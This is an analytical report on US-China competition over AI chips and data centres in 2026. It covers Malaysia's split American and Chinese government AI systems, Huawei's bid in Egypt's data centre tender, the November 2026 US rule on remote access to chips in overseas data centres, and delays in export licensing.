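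Malaysian officials disliked the request but intended to go along with it because of the money. They were preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, and still had to decide how the two would work together and which government data each would hold. As of 9 December, no one appears to have announced a contract for Huawei's chips or a final supplier for either system.

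The American system could bring back the problem that worried Anwar, because the Cloud Act may apply to data hosted by Amazon or IBM. Telekom Malaysia could reduce that risk by owning and running the machines itself. Officials could also keep the most sensitive files off the American system, but those files might not be safer on the Chinese one.

### Whether the Huawei option improved the American terms

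Huawei's presence probably won Malaysia an American offer. Rubio called about seven weeks after the report that Malaysia was leaning towards Ascend, and asked about that project. The $50 million is about a tenth of the planned budget. Like cheap credit, it makes the American deal more valuable without loosening the conditions, which Washington could have done instead.

According to the 凤凰网 summary, American limits on chip exports would not affect the US-backed system. This looks like a relaxation, but whether it is one depends on who owns the servers. The November 2026 rule, which restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, already excludes American-owned recipients, so the system might not need an exemption if IBM or Amazon owned the servers. If Telekom Malaysia owned them, the exemption would be a concession that other Malaysian operators did not get.

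The terms became tighter for the rest of the country. Washington was probably not punishing Malaysia for talking to Huawei, since the November rule also covered four other countries and BIS was concerned with remote access. Still, a plausible Huawei offer did not protect Malaysia from the rule, which fits the prediction that competition would weaken security conditions against diversion less than other terms. The new licences could even make Huawei more attractive to Malaysian-owned data centres by making American chips slower to obtain.

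Malaysia did best at avoiding demands to exclude Chinese suppliers. G42 had to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft would invest, whereas Rubio reportedly asked Malaysia to let US suppliers in alongside Chinese ones. This may be because Malaysia had kept the option of using Chinese suppliers, but it was also asking for much less than the hundreds of thousands of chips planned for the UAE. The terms of the $50 million are not public, and they could still restrict what Telekom Malaysia buys from Huawei or how it connects the two systems.

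Malaysia's splitting of the platform into two systems makes more sense as insurance than as a bluff or a purely commercial choice, because neither Washington nor Beijing could then cut off the whole project. A government that had used Huawei only as a bluff could have dropped it once the American money arrived, and would hardly have resented Rubio's request. A purely commercial buyer would be reluctant to pay for two sets of software and engineers.

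## Egypt's 2026 tender for government data centres

On 26 August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had bid in an Egyptian tender for government AI data centres, and that the US State Department was trying to organise a rival offer. This may be the first time American and Chinese suppliers have competed directly for one government's AI data centre, according to *هواوي" تعرض على مصر بناء مراكز ذكاء اصطناعي.. وواشنطن تتحرك*, an Arabic version of the report in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية. In Malaysia, by contrast, Washington had asked for a share of a project that already leaned towards Huawei.

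Two weeks later Egypt announced a $1 billion data centre with Nvidia technology. This project was separate from the tender, which appears to have had no winner by early December.

### Huawei's bid

Huawei offered 1,408 chips from its Ascend 950 series for a cloud on which Egypt could train AI models. Another 600 chips, either from the same series or the older 910B, would go into two smaller clusters for running trained models. Huawei planned to build everything in 12 months. *Huawei bid to build Egypt’s AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (Stan, 2026) says that Bloomberg's reporter relied on unnamed people and on documents she had reviewed. The bid is therefore better documented than the Malaysian announcement of 2025, which Huawei contradicted.

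The order is little more than 1 per cent of the number of chips that DeepSeek plans to install at its site in Inner Mongolia, so Huawei could plausibly fill it despite the chip shortage in China. If all 2,008 chips were 950DTs, they would match about 450 of Nvidia's B200s on 8-bit operations. That would be enough to run models for several ministries and analyse a lot of video, but far too little to train a leading model.

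A sale would bring Huawei revenue and its first confirmed export of Ascend chips. It had spent over a year trying to sell them abroad, Stan notes, and in 2025 it offered foreign buyers only its second-best model. To prepare the market, it also held an AI data centre summit in Egypt in April 2026 and released a reference design for North Africa, as Arab Finance's *Huawei unveils North Africa AI strategy at AI Data Center Innovation Summit* (2026) reported.

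The bid named the Chinese company iFlytek as a partner. The US government put iFlytek on the Entity List in October 2019, along with other companies it accused of helping to repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to الاقتصادية, the two companies offered Egypt tools that recognise vehicles and people using a national population database, and a platform that would show the whole city on one screen. One slide in their 102-page presentation included the badge of China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the Chinese police, among examples of video applications.

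According to the reports, the data centres were for military, surveillance and other government use. It is unclear from them whether Egypt asked for all of these uses or Huawei added some as a sales pitch, and the text of the tender is not public. The price is also unknown, as is whether China offered credit and on what terms Huawei's engineers could enter the buildings.

### The American response

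By the time the story appeared, the State Department had approached Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft about forming a consortium. How fast American officials reacted is unclear, because nobody has reported when they first heard of Huawei's bid, though Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, calls the reaction immediate.

The telephone calls to three companies did not amount to a bid. MENA Startup Digest's *Huawei Bids to Supply Egypt With 2,008 AI Chips* noted that nobody had confirmed an American proposal. In early September theCUBE Research called Egypt the first country to receive bids from both superpowers, but described the American bid as outreach to the three companies. Microsoft declined to comment on it and the other two did not respond. No price, loan, guarantee, completion date or conditions for an American offer have become public since.

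In August the American AI Exports Program had not yet chosen any packages or opened its route for single deals, so the State Department had to put together an offer from scratch. Huawei already had one in a 102-page presentation.

An American offer would also need export licences, because the United States has required approval for AI chip shipments to Egypt since 2023. A consortium could hardly promise a delivery date before BIS had reviewed the buyer. US officials could instead have tried to make Huawei's Ascend chips less attractive by repeating their May 2025 warning about them. It is unclear whether they did so in their talks with Cairo.

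### What Egypt signed in September

President Xi Jinping arrived in Cairo on 1 September for his first visit in ten years, and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi to expand cooperation on AI and technology. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hendy, met a US consortium, and that Egypt soon afterwards announced its first large AI data centre, a 200-megawatt facility with Nvidia technology. Lee was writing for Alhurra, a news outlet created with US government funding.

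The consortium Hendy met was a group of American data centre developers working with the company Heka Data, according to Telecompaper's *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*. Hendy and the consortium discussed a large data centre and AI hub that would use Egypt's fibre-optic and undersea cables. The consortium does not appear to have been the State Department's group, and it did not sign the September deal.

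Vodafone Business (part of the British telecoms group), Cassava Technologies (an African data centre and network company) and Elsewedy Electric (an Egyptian engineering group) signed a $1bn deal for an AI data centre in Egypt. Williams (2026), in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre*, dates the signing to 8 September, but Amwal Al Ghad's *Egypt launches $1bn data centre project, first sovereign AI facility* has Hendy witnessing it on Wednesday 9 September. None of the three companies is American. The American part of the deal is Nvidia's technology.

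| | Huawei's bid | The September deal |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Answer to a government tender | Private joint venture |
| Companies | Huawei and iFlytek | Vodafone Business, Cassava and Elsewedy, using Nvidia technology |
| AI chips | 2,008 | Not announced |
| Timetable | 12 months | 20 megawatts within three years, perhaps 200 later |
| Money | Not public | About $200 million at first, $1 billion at full size |
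| Latest known state | No award announced | No construction milestones or customer contracts reported by 7 November |

The headline figures of 200 megawatts and $1 billion are what the partners hope to reach eventually. tech.africa's *Egypt's first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn* pointed out that the partners had not named a site or a number of chips. Even so, the 20-megawatt first phase could be larger than Huawei's whole project. Humain's October order in Saudi Arabia works out at about 3 kilowatts per Nvidia chip. At that rate, 20 megawatts would power more than 6,000 chips if all of it went to AI chips.

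Cassava's plans for Egypt also predate the contest. Business Quest's *Cassava to upgrade its data centres with NVIDIA supercomputers* shows that before June 2025 the company had named Egypt as a later site for Nvidia computing, after South Africa. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US $ 700m AI data centre rollout* describes a plan for 12,000 more Nvidia chips across Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. Huawei's bid may have sped up the Egyptian part or persuaded the minister to attend the signing, but it cannot have been the origin of the plan.

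The two projects do overlap in one respect. TelcoTitans' *Vodafone signs pair of data centre deals in $1bn AI bet* describes a separate agreement between Vodafone and Cassava for an "AI factory", a service that rents out Nvidia computing power. Government bodies can use it too, according to Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory Through Vodafone Business Partnership*. A ministry that wanted computing power for tax records or hospital scans could rent it there and would need less from the tender, but an army is much less likely to run its systems on a shared commercial cloud.

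Delivery is also uncertain. Williams cites a report that Cassava promised to provide Nvidia computing in South Africa by June 2025 but began installing it only in March 2026. Electricity could cause further delay, although bringing in Elsewedy, which builds substations and cables, is a sensible precaution.

Later in September, Hendy's ministry was preparing a memorandum of understanding with Nvidia on AI, computing and digital skills (Whitehead, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*, 2026). In November, the American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties announced a $750 million AI data centre in the New Administrative Capital, the city Egypt is building east of Cairo (XOL Africa, *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt’s New Capital*, 2026). Neither is known to be an award under the tender.

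### Surveillance and military use

Neither side has publicly proposed limits on what Egypt could do with the machines. Huawei declined to comment on its bid, and iFlytek did not answer Bloomberg's questions. Egypt's foreign ministry did not answer either, so the government has neither defended nor denied the reported uses. It has publicly argued for new data centres as a way to keep data in the country and attract investment.

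A State Department spokesperson told Bloomberg that Egypt was one of dozens of countries in talks about American AI, and that Washington was ready to help them deploy it in a way that respected their sovereignty. China makes much the same promise. The spokesperson did not mention surveillance or the army, and Bloomberg could not establish which uses an American offer would serve or whether Washington would restrict any of them. The public evidence suggests that the United States tried to change the supplier, but there is no sign so far that it tried to change what the data centres would be used for.

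US export rules would allow BIS to try to prevent surveillance by writing a ban on it into a licence, and in 2020 BIS adopted a policy of considering human rights when it reviews most applications. But the rules do not generally bar the Egyptian army or police from buying AI chips. Egypt is in Country Group D:4, so it is subject to the restriction on goods for longer-range missiles and drones, but that restriction does not cover military data processing in general. The July 2026 rule on the UAE let that country's armed forces have AI chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule's human rights clause would have covered an approved operator in Egypt, but BIS never enforced it.

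Washington's record with Egypt also suggests that it would not insist. The United States gives Egypt about $1.3 billion in military aid a year, and Congress has made part of it conditional on progress on human rights. In September 2024 the Biden administration released the full amount anyway, citing Egypt's importance to American security.

American companies have sold surveillance equipment in Egypt too. In 2019 Honeywell announced a contract for a security system in the New Administrative Capital with more than 6,000 cameras and software to monitor crowds and pick out suspicious people. If the State Department's consortium had won the tender and supplied the same functions, the main difference for residents would have been that the chips behind the cameras were American.

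An American cloud operator might still impose its own restrictions on use. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after the Guardian reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft enforced its conditions of use only after that report, and it could do so because it ran the cloud. Nvidia and AMD would have much less control over servers that the Egyptian government owned.

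Rights groups were worried about Egyptian surveillance long before this tender. In 2014 Amnesty International condemned an interior ministry tender for a system to monitor social media, and warned that the authorities could use it against peaceful critics. In 2023 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used the spyware Predator to target the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, a former member of parliament who planned to run for president. Citizen Lab attributed the attack to the Egyptian government with high confidence.

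A tool that matches faces against a population database would allow this sort of monitoring on a much larger scale. The same database could also help a hospital identify an unconscious patient, so the main objection is that no one could stop the computers from being misused. Egypt's 2020 data protection law would do little to prevent misuse, because it exempts personal data held by national security bodies, including the defence and interior ministries.

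Under the bargaining model, Washington might have reason to avoid the subject of surveillance. A ban on surveillance is a nuisance to most buyers, but it removes much of the reason to buy for a security ministry that wants the system partly for that purpose. Huawei is also offering the same functions with no known limit. An American team that wanted the contract could more easily offer cheaper credit, or add a security condition such as controls on remote access, which Egyptian officers might welcome for their own reasons.

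### What Egypt gained from two bidders

American AI companies had not treated Egypt as a target market, according to الاقتصادية, and it had not been a priority for the Trump administration's AI diplomacy. A Huawei bid to supply about 2,000 chips drew US attention to the country and prompted the State Department to approach three of the world's largest technology companies.

Anything beyond that is hard to show. Egypt has announced no American loan, discount or licence for the tender, and BIS has not moved the country to a more favourable Country Group. The memorandum with Nvidia could have resulted from the contest or simply from Cassava's plans. Private investors were also building data centres before Huawei's bid became public. In June 2026 the telecoms regulator issued its tenth data centre licence in two years, for a $400 million facility.

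In one respect, the American terms are worse for Egypt than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. The exporter now has to apply to BIS, whereas the rule exempted small orders, up to a total processing performance of 26.9 million a year. Huawei's whole order comes to about 16 million if every chip is a 950DT, so Egypt could probably have bought the American equivalent under that exemption.

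Egypt has less to offer Washington than the UAE, which has pledged $1.4 trillion in investment. Egypt, by contrast, has been borrowing from the IMF. Its main advantages are its position on the cables between Europe and Asia, its long security partnership with the United States and the possibility that it will buy from China. Egypt will lose most of that last advantage once it signs with either side, so it has a reason to take its time. But waiting also delays the system, and by early December more than three months had passed, over a quarter of the time Huawei said it needed to build it.

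Adeli also worries that Egypt would find its first supplier hard to replace. That worry is fair for a population database, which would be hard to move, but less convincing for the country as a whole, because Vodafone and Cassava plan to sell Nvidia computing in Egypt whoever wins the tender.

Jordan would be a useful comparison because it is also a close American partner in Group D:4 but has no reported Huawei bid of this kind. If Washington offered Egypt faster licences or cheaper finance than it offered Jordan for a similar project, that would be good evidence that Huawei's competing bid had helped Egypt get better terms.

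## The November 2026 US rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026, the day the Commerce Department announced its first 33 export consortia, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a 132-page rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restricted the supply of chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it required a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Washington tightened its terms even though Huawei had recently bid for Egypt's government data centres and Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips, which suggests that competition does not simply lead the US to loosen its conditions.

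### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

US export law had long treated exporting a chip differently from giving someone remote access to it. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. A company needed a licence to send an advanced Nvidia server to Shanghai, but not to let an engineer there log in to the same server in Malaysia.

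Chinese companies could not get round this by buying chips through a foreign branch. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, wherever it operates. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule left some doubt about this requirement, but BIS confirmed it in guidance on 31 May 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) explains. The guidance did not oblige legitimate data centre operators to stop using chips they had already installed, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). After the guidance, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could still rent advanced Nvidia chips from another company there, even though it needed a licence to buy them.

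Congress had been trying to close this gap. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving BIS such broad power over an international business. By contrast, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

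The bill had still not become law when BIS acted, so BIS used the power it already had. The November rule controls the chip and makes the licence depend on who will use the chip's computing power. It does not treat renting out computing power as an export. The rule probably leaves out chips in American data centres, because nobody exports them. A Chinese company renting servers in Virginia would instead fall under the bill in Congress.

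### Megaspeed and the authorship of the rule

The immediate cause of the rule was a scandal over Megaspeed International, the Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese companies. According to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Newsday, 2026), Megaspeed used data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, and US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China. Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

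In the week before the rule, Singapore's government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations. The company had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the servers may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia said it was also looking into re-exports. Scrutiny of Jensen Huang's ties to a former head of Megaspeed led to his resignation from Nvidia.

Shipping the servers on to China without a licence was already illegal, but BIS's published opinions had allowed operators to rent them to Chinese customers. The new rule nonetheless makes what Morrison Foerster call "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely. Operators who relied on the old opinions may therefore have to defend past business as well as change their current contracts.

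The affair also set the Treasury and Commerce departments against each other. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. BIS then announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

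The Commerce Department is responsible for promoting American exports, so it has more to lose from a missed sale in Johor than the Treasury or the National Security Council. The bargaining model leaves out this difference because it treats the US government as one supplier that weighs strict terms against a lost sale. The rule may therefore reflect who was in charge that month more than how officials rated Huawei's offer.

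### Who needs a licence

Both new controls apply to advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them. In the table, "Chinese" also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

| Overseas data centre | Large Chinese customers | Licence for more advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned, in any country | Yes or no | Needed since 2023 |
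| Any other owner, in any country | Yes | Needed, with case-by-case review |
| American-owned, in one of the five countries | No | Not needed if the exporter meets reporting requirements |
| Any other owner, in one of the five countries | No | Needed |
| Any other owner, in a country such as Poland | No | Not needed |

The first control covers data centres anywhere in the world that serve companies from embargoed countries. Some press summaries got the scope wrong. Johnson, for instance, described the control as covering data centres in those countries. The second control does not apply to an American cloud company in Malaysia, but the first does, so the company also has to keep track of its Chinese customers.

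A Chinese customer counts as "large" when a data centre provides it with more than 12 million in total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200s or 330 of its B200s. Operators cannot get under the limit by splitting a customer's work between two buildings on the same network, because the rule adds together linked data centres that share resources and work as a unit.

The limit is low enough to matter for training. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have about the same processing score as H200s. Such a cluster would be nearly three times the limit. But a company that only wants to run a finished model could probably rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because running a model for separate groups of customers does not require the fast links between chips that training does.

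The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. This helps companies like ByteDance, which has planned large data centres in Malaysia. BIS argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day, so the exemption's effectiveness depends on how well the operator knows what its customer is doing.

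The rule also covers chips that foreign companies design. Chip factories and packaging plants must presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. BIS narrowed the ways to show this when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. These countries now include Singapore and Malaysia, so the rule could hinder chip designers there who have never had a Chinese customer.

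### What operators must find out

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including whether people in China directly or indirectly own or control them. For example, an operator in Johor whose customer is registered in Singapore must find out who owns that customer. If the ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen, the customer counts as Chinese. The rule also covers "indirect access", so if a customer is a cloud company, the operator has to ask whether it is reselling the computing power.

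Whether a licence is needed depends on "knowledge" of how the chips will be used. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that a use is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by avoiding questions. The licence requirement also applies after delivery. If a data centre opens with only Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, its owner or operator must get a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

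Companies cannot rely on the usual allowance for foreign-made goods with a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster points out that the control still applies to a US-origin chip inside a foreign server. The firm also suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

For American-owned data centres in the five countries, the reporting duty falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips. The rule gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, because a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers and excellent security still has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor does not. Any country that wants sovereign AI will dislike this, since the quickest way to get the chips is to let an American company own them.

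### Deadlines and threats

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then will not be enough if BIS has not granted the licence. Shipments already on their way may qualify for a 30-day grace period. The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS could revise the rule afterwards.

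The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

These threats go beyond the conditions in an ordinary licence, which bind the exporter and the recipient. Malaysia could lose access to chips, or pay higher tariffs, because its officials failed to catch a private company. That gives its government a strong reason to check data centres even though no agreement with Washington requires it to.

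### Selling chips to China while restricting rentals

In January 2026, the same week the House voted to restrict Chinese access to American chips abroad, BIS made it easier to sell some of those chips to China itself. Until then, BIS refused licences by default for chips like Nvidia's H200. Under the January rule, it considers each application on its merits if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter meets the conditions on volume, customer checks and military use described earlier.

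The two rules work together reasonably well to control how many chips Chinese companies can use. The cap on shipments to China would achieve little if a Chinese company could rent as many chips as it liked in Malaysia. Data centres there could also offer newer models, such as the B200, that the January rule does not cover. Since November, BIS has had to approve both the sale and any large rental, case by case.

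Restricting rentals while allowing sales makes less sense as a way to slow Chinese AI. BIS says the November rule will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, but thousands of H200s in Shanghai would help them train those models. A rented chip is also easier to control than a sold one, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer within hours, while nobody can recall a server from a Chinese company's own building. If training were the only concern, allowing supervised rentals and refusing the sales would make more sense.

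Money and diplomacy help to explain the difference. When President Trump announced the H200 sales in December 2025, he said the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, but it gets no share of rent paid to a Malaysian data centre. Relations with Beijing influenced policy in both directions. The administration may have held back on Megaspeed to protect its trade truce with China, but it released the November rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi.

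### Malaysia's response

Malaysia had a lot of investment at risk. It had attracted nearly $100 billion for data centres since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing brought in 123.5 billion ringgit, about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Wen (2026) explained in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that Southeast Asia appealed to investors partly because Chinese customers could use American computing power there. The rule makes that access much harder to offer.

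Lenders reacted before BIS had published anything. On 13 November bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had halted, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). A bank that lends against 15 years of rent cannot easily price the risk that the main tenant will need a licence from Washington. In a report published after the rule took effect, Mustaffa describes investors and lenders reassessing the sector, with projects that depend on Chinese AI companies most at risk.

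Malaysia's first response was to cooperate. On 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should comply. Malaysiakini reported that the ministry planned to notify all the approved projects once Washington had officially communicated its requirements. Johari also asked the US to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data centre services for third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Both questions are sensible, because many operators rent space or machines to cloud companies that have their own customers.

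By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He cannot accept one part and reject the other, since the exporter needs its licence whatever Malaysia thinks. The new licence requirement for Malaysia largely spares American-owned data centres, so he objects to the part that matters most. In practice he seems to be promising not to turn Chinese investors away himself. They can still build in Malaysia, but may have trouble getting Nvidia chips.

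### Will buyers comply or diversify?

Supporters of strict controls expect buyers to comply because American chips are better and more plentiful. Opponents expect buyers to look for other suppliers as well, a prediction they also made about the Diffusion Rule. Malaysia's early response fits the first prediction better, but ministers can call for compliance within two days, while a data centre needs months to choose and install different chips.

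Malaysia's plan for two government AI systems, one American and one Chinese, is weak evidence for the second prediction, because the government was already leaning towards Huawei in September, ten weeks before the rule. Better evidence would be a privately owned data centre that had planned to use Nvidia chips but ordered Ascend chips instead.

Operators that built data centres for Chinese customers have the strongest reason to switch to Huawei's Ascend chips. They would not need the new licences for those chips, although BIS has warned that using them could itself breach US rules. But many Chinese AI companies came to Malaysia because they could use Nvidia chips there. If they have to use Ascend, they might as well do so in China, where Huawei's engineers are close by and most of its limited supply already goes. Some of these data centres may therefore take American tenants or stand empty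 instead of using Huawei servers.

For locally owned operators without Chinese customers, the rule mainly causes delay. If BIS decides within weeks, most will probably stay with Nvidia. If it takes many months, their customers could move to an American-owned competitor nearby, which would be a more immediate threat to the operators than to Nvidia.

Governments that want a few thousand chips for their own use are the most likely to diversify, since Huawei might be able to supply that many. The rule also shows them how quickly the US can change its terms. In mid-November a Malaysian buyer could import Nvidia chips without a US licence, and a week later it needed one. Even for a government that thinks Nvidia's chips are much better, buying some Chinese equipment would be reasonable insurance against the next change.

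Some companies might hide a Chinese customer behind a chain of shell companies and continue to rent out Nvidia chips. The rule makes Chinese customers more valuable to companies willing to hide them, because honest competitors have to turn them away or wait for a licence.

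## Speed and safeguards: what checks cost in time, and proposals to shorten them

For a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers, the main burden of the November rule is the wait for a licence. BIS's *§ 750.4 Procedures for processing license applications* gives the agency 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Many chip exporters were already waiting longer than that before the rule added five countries to BIS's workload. But much of the wait does not come from the checks, and a review that runs during construction does not delay the project.

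### How long BIS takes

*Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the steps in reviewing a license application. BIS has nine days for a first look and may then consult other departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. Committees settle disagreements, and time spent waiting for the applicant to answer BIS doesn't count toward the deadlines.

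BIS's average processing time for export license applications rose from 38 days in 2023 to 62 in 2025, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), which took the figures from BIS's reports to Congress. Chip companies reported waits longer than these averages. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* gives an industry average wait for exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain. CSIS surveyed 31 exporters in early 2026.

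| Applications | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| All goods, official average | 2023 | 38 |
| All goods, official average | 2025 | 62 |
| Chips for allies, industry average | First half of 2025 | 76 |
| Surveyed firms that do not mainly sell to China, median | Early 2026 | 135 |
| Surveyed firms that mainly sell to China, median | Early 2026 | 210 |

The survey probably overstates the usual wait. CSIS recruited respondents through industry associations that want faster licensing, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. The 135-day figure comes from only seven firms. The official average probably understates the wait for shipments such as Nvidia servers, because it includes many routine goods. There appears to be no published average for AI chips going to partner countries.

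BIS has about 500 people, according to Timura and Toussaint's *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), and several longtime officials left in 2025. The Commerce Department lost roughly a fifth of its staff, according to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. The backlog began in February 2025, when BIS put applications on hold during a policy review (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025)). A long government shutdown later that year made the backlog worse. BIS processed nearly 20 per cent fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so the longer waits did not result from processing more applications.

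The delays do not seem to result from more careful review. Several companies told CSIS that applications for China had reached the final stage and then sat until BIS's leaders decided on a policy. Such a hold may be a quiet way of refusing, but officials learn nothing new about the buyer from it. CSIS concluded that the problems were mainly administrative, and recommended hiring more licensing officers who understand chips and letting career staff decide routine cases.

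In April 2026 Representatives Gregory Meeks and Darrell Issa proposed a bill that would direct BIS to decide license applications within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*). The regulations already set that limit, so the bill's reporting requirements may matter more. BIS would have to disclose median processing times and how many applications it had approved, denied or returned without action, according to the bill's text published by the U.S. Congress. These figures would show whether an understaffed BIS was meeting the deadline by sending applications back.

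BIS may miss the November rule's deadline of 17 February 2027 for data centres that already serve large Chinese customers. An application filed on the day the rule took effect would get an answer around 20 January if BIS took 62 days, but not until 3 April if it took 135.

### When a licence delays a project

Most new data centres take much longer to build than BIS takes to decide on an export licence. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that construction takes two to three years, and that new transmission lines in rich countries take four to eight. Elon Musk's xAI installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months in 2024, but it started with an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for power. Chips can also be slow to arrive. In October 2024 Morgan Stanley analysts reported that Nvidia's new Blackwell chips were sold out for the next 12 months.

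A licence delays a project only if it arrives after everything else is ready. The following examples use round numbers:

| Project | Everything else ready | Exporter applies | Review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New building, early application | Month 24 | Month 0 | 6 months | None |
| New building, late application | Month 24 | Month 22 | 6 months | 4 months |
| New building, bank lends only after approval | Month 30 | Month 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
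| Existing hall with power, chips in stock | Month 2 | Month 0 | 6 months | 4 months |
| The same hall, faster review | Month 2 | Month 0 | 2 months | None |

Applying early is usually possible, because a licence generally lasts four years. But the application has to name the recipient and the chips, and a buyer planning two years ahead may not know which chips it will want. The third row is the most worrying for a country like Malaysia, because lenders there are already nervous, and if they wait for the licence before lending, the builders have to wait too.

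An unpredictable review can also do more harm than a long one. An American group competing with Huawei's twelve-month timetable in Egypt could fit a four-month review into the construction period, but it could not safely promise a completion date if the review might take two months or ten. Several of the companies CSIS surveyed had stopped pursuing some sales for this reason.

### What has to come before delivery

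Ownership checks are of little use after the servers have shipped, since discovering that a buyer is a front company does not bring them back. BIS also needs to know before shipment who the first large customers will be and whether the site is secure, and it should ask how much electricity the site has. At 3 kilowatts per chip, the figure for Humain's order, 10,000 chips need roughly 30 megawatts. A buyer with a 5-megawatt connection probably plans to send most of the chips elsewhere.

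Server exports by Aivres, a Californian company, show what can happen when the rules do not require the right checks. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) reports a New York Times finding that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the machines ended up serving Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Aivres belongs to the Chinese server maker Inspur, which has been on the Entity List since 2023. Aivres itself was not on the list, but anyone who looked up its owner could have seen the connection.

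Other checks can only happen after delivery, because they involve counting the chips on site, inspecting customer logs or reviewing how people use the machines. Postponing these checks does not reduce security, provided that someone eventually does them. The Diffusion Rule's delay of its site security standards was riskier, at least for a new operator with a large first shipment.

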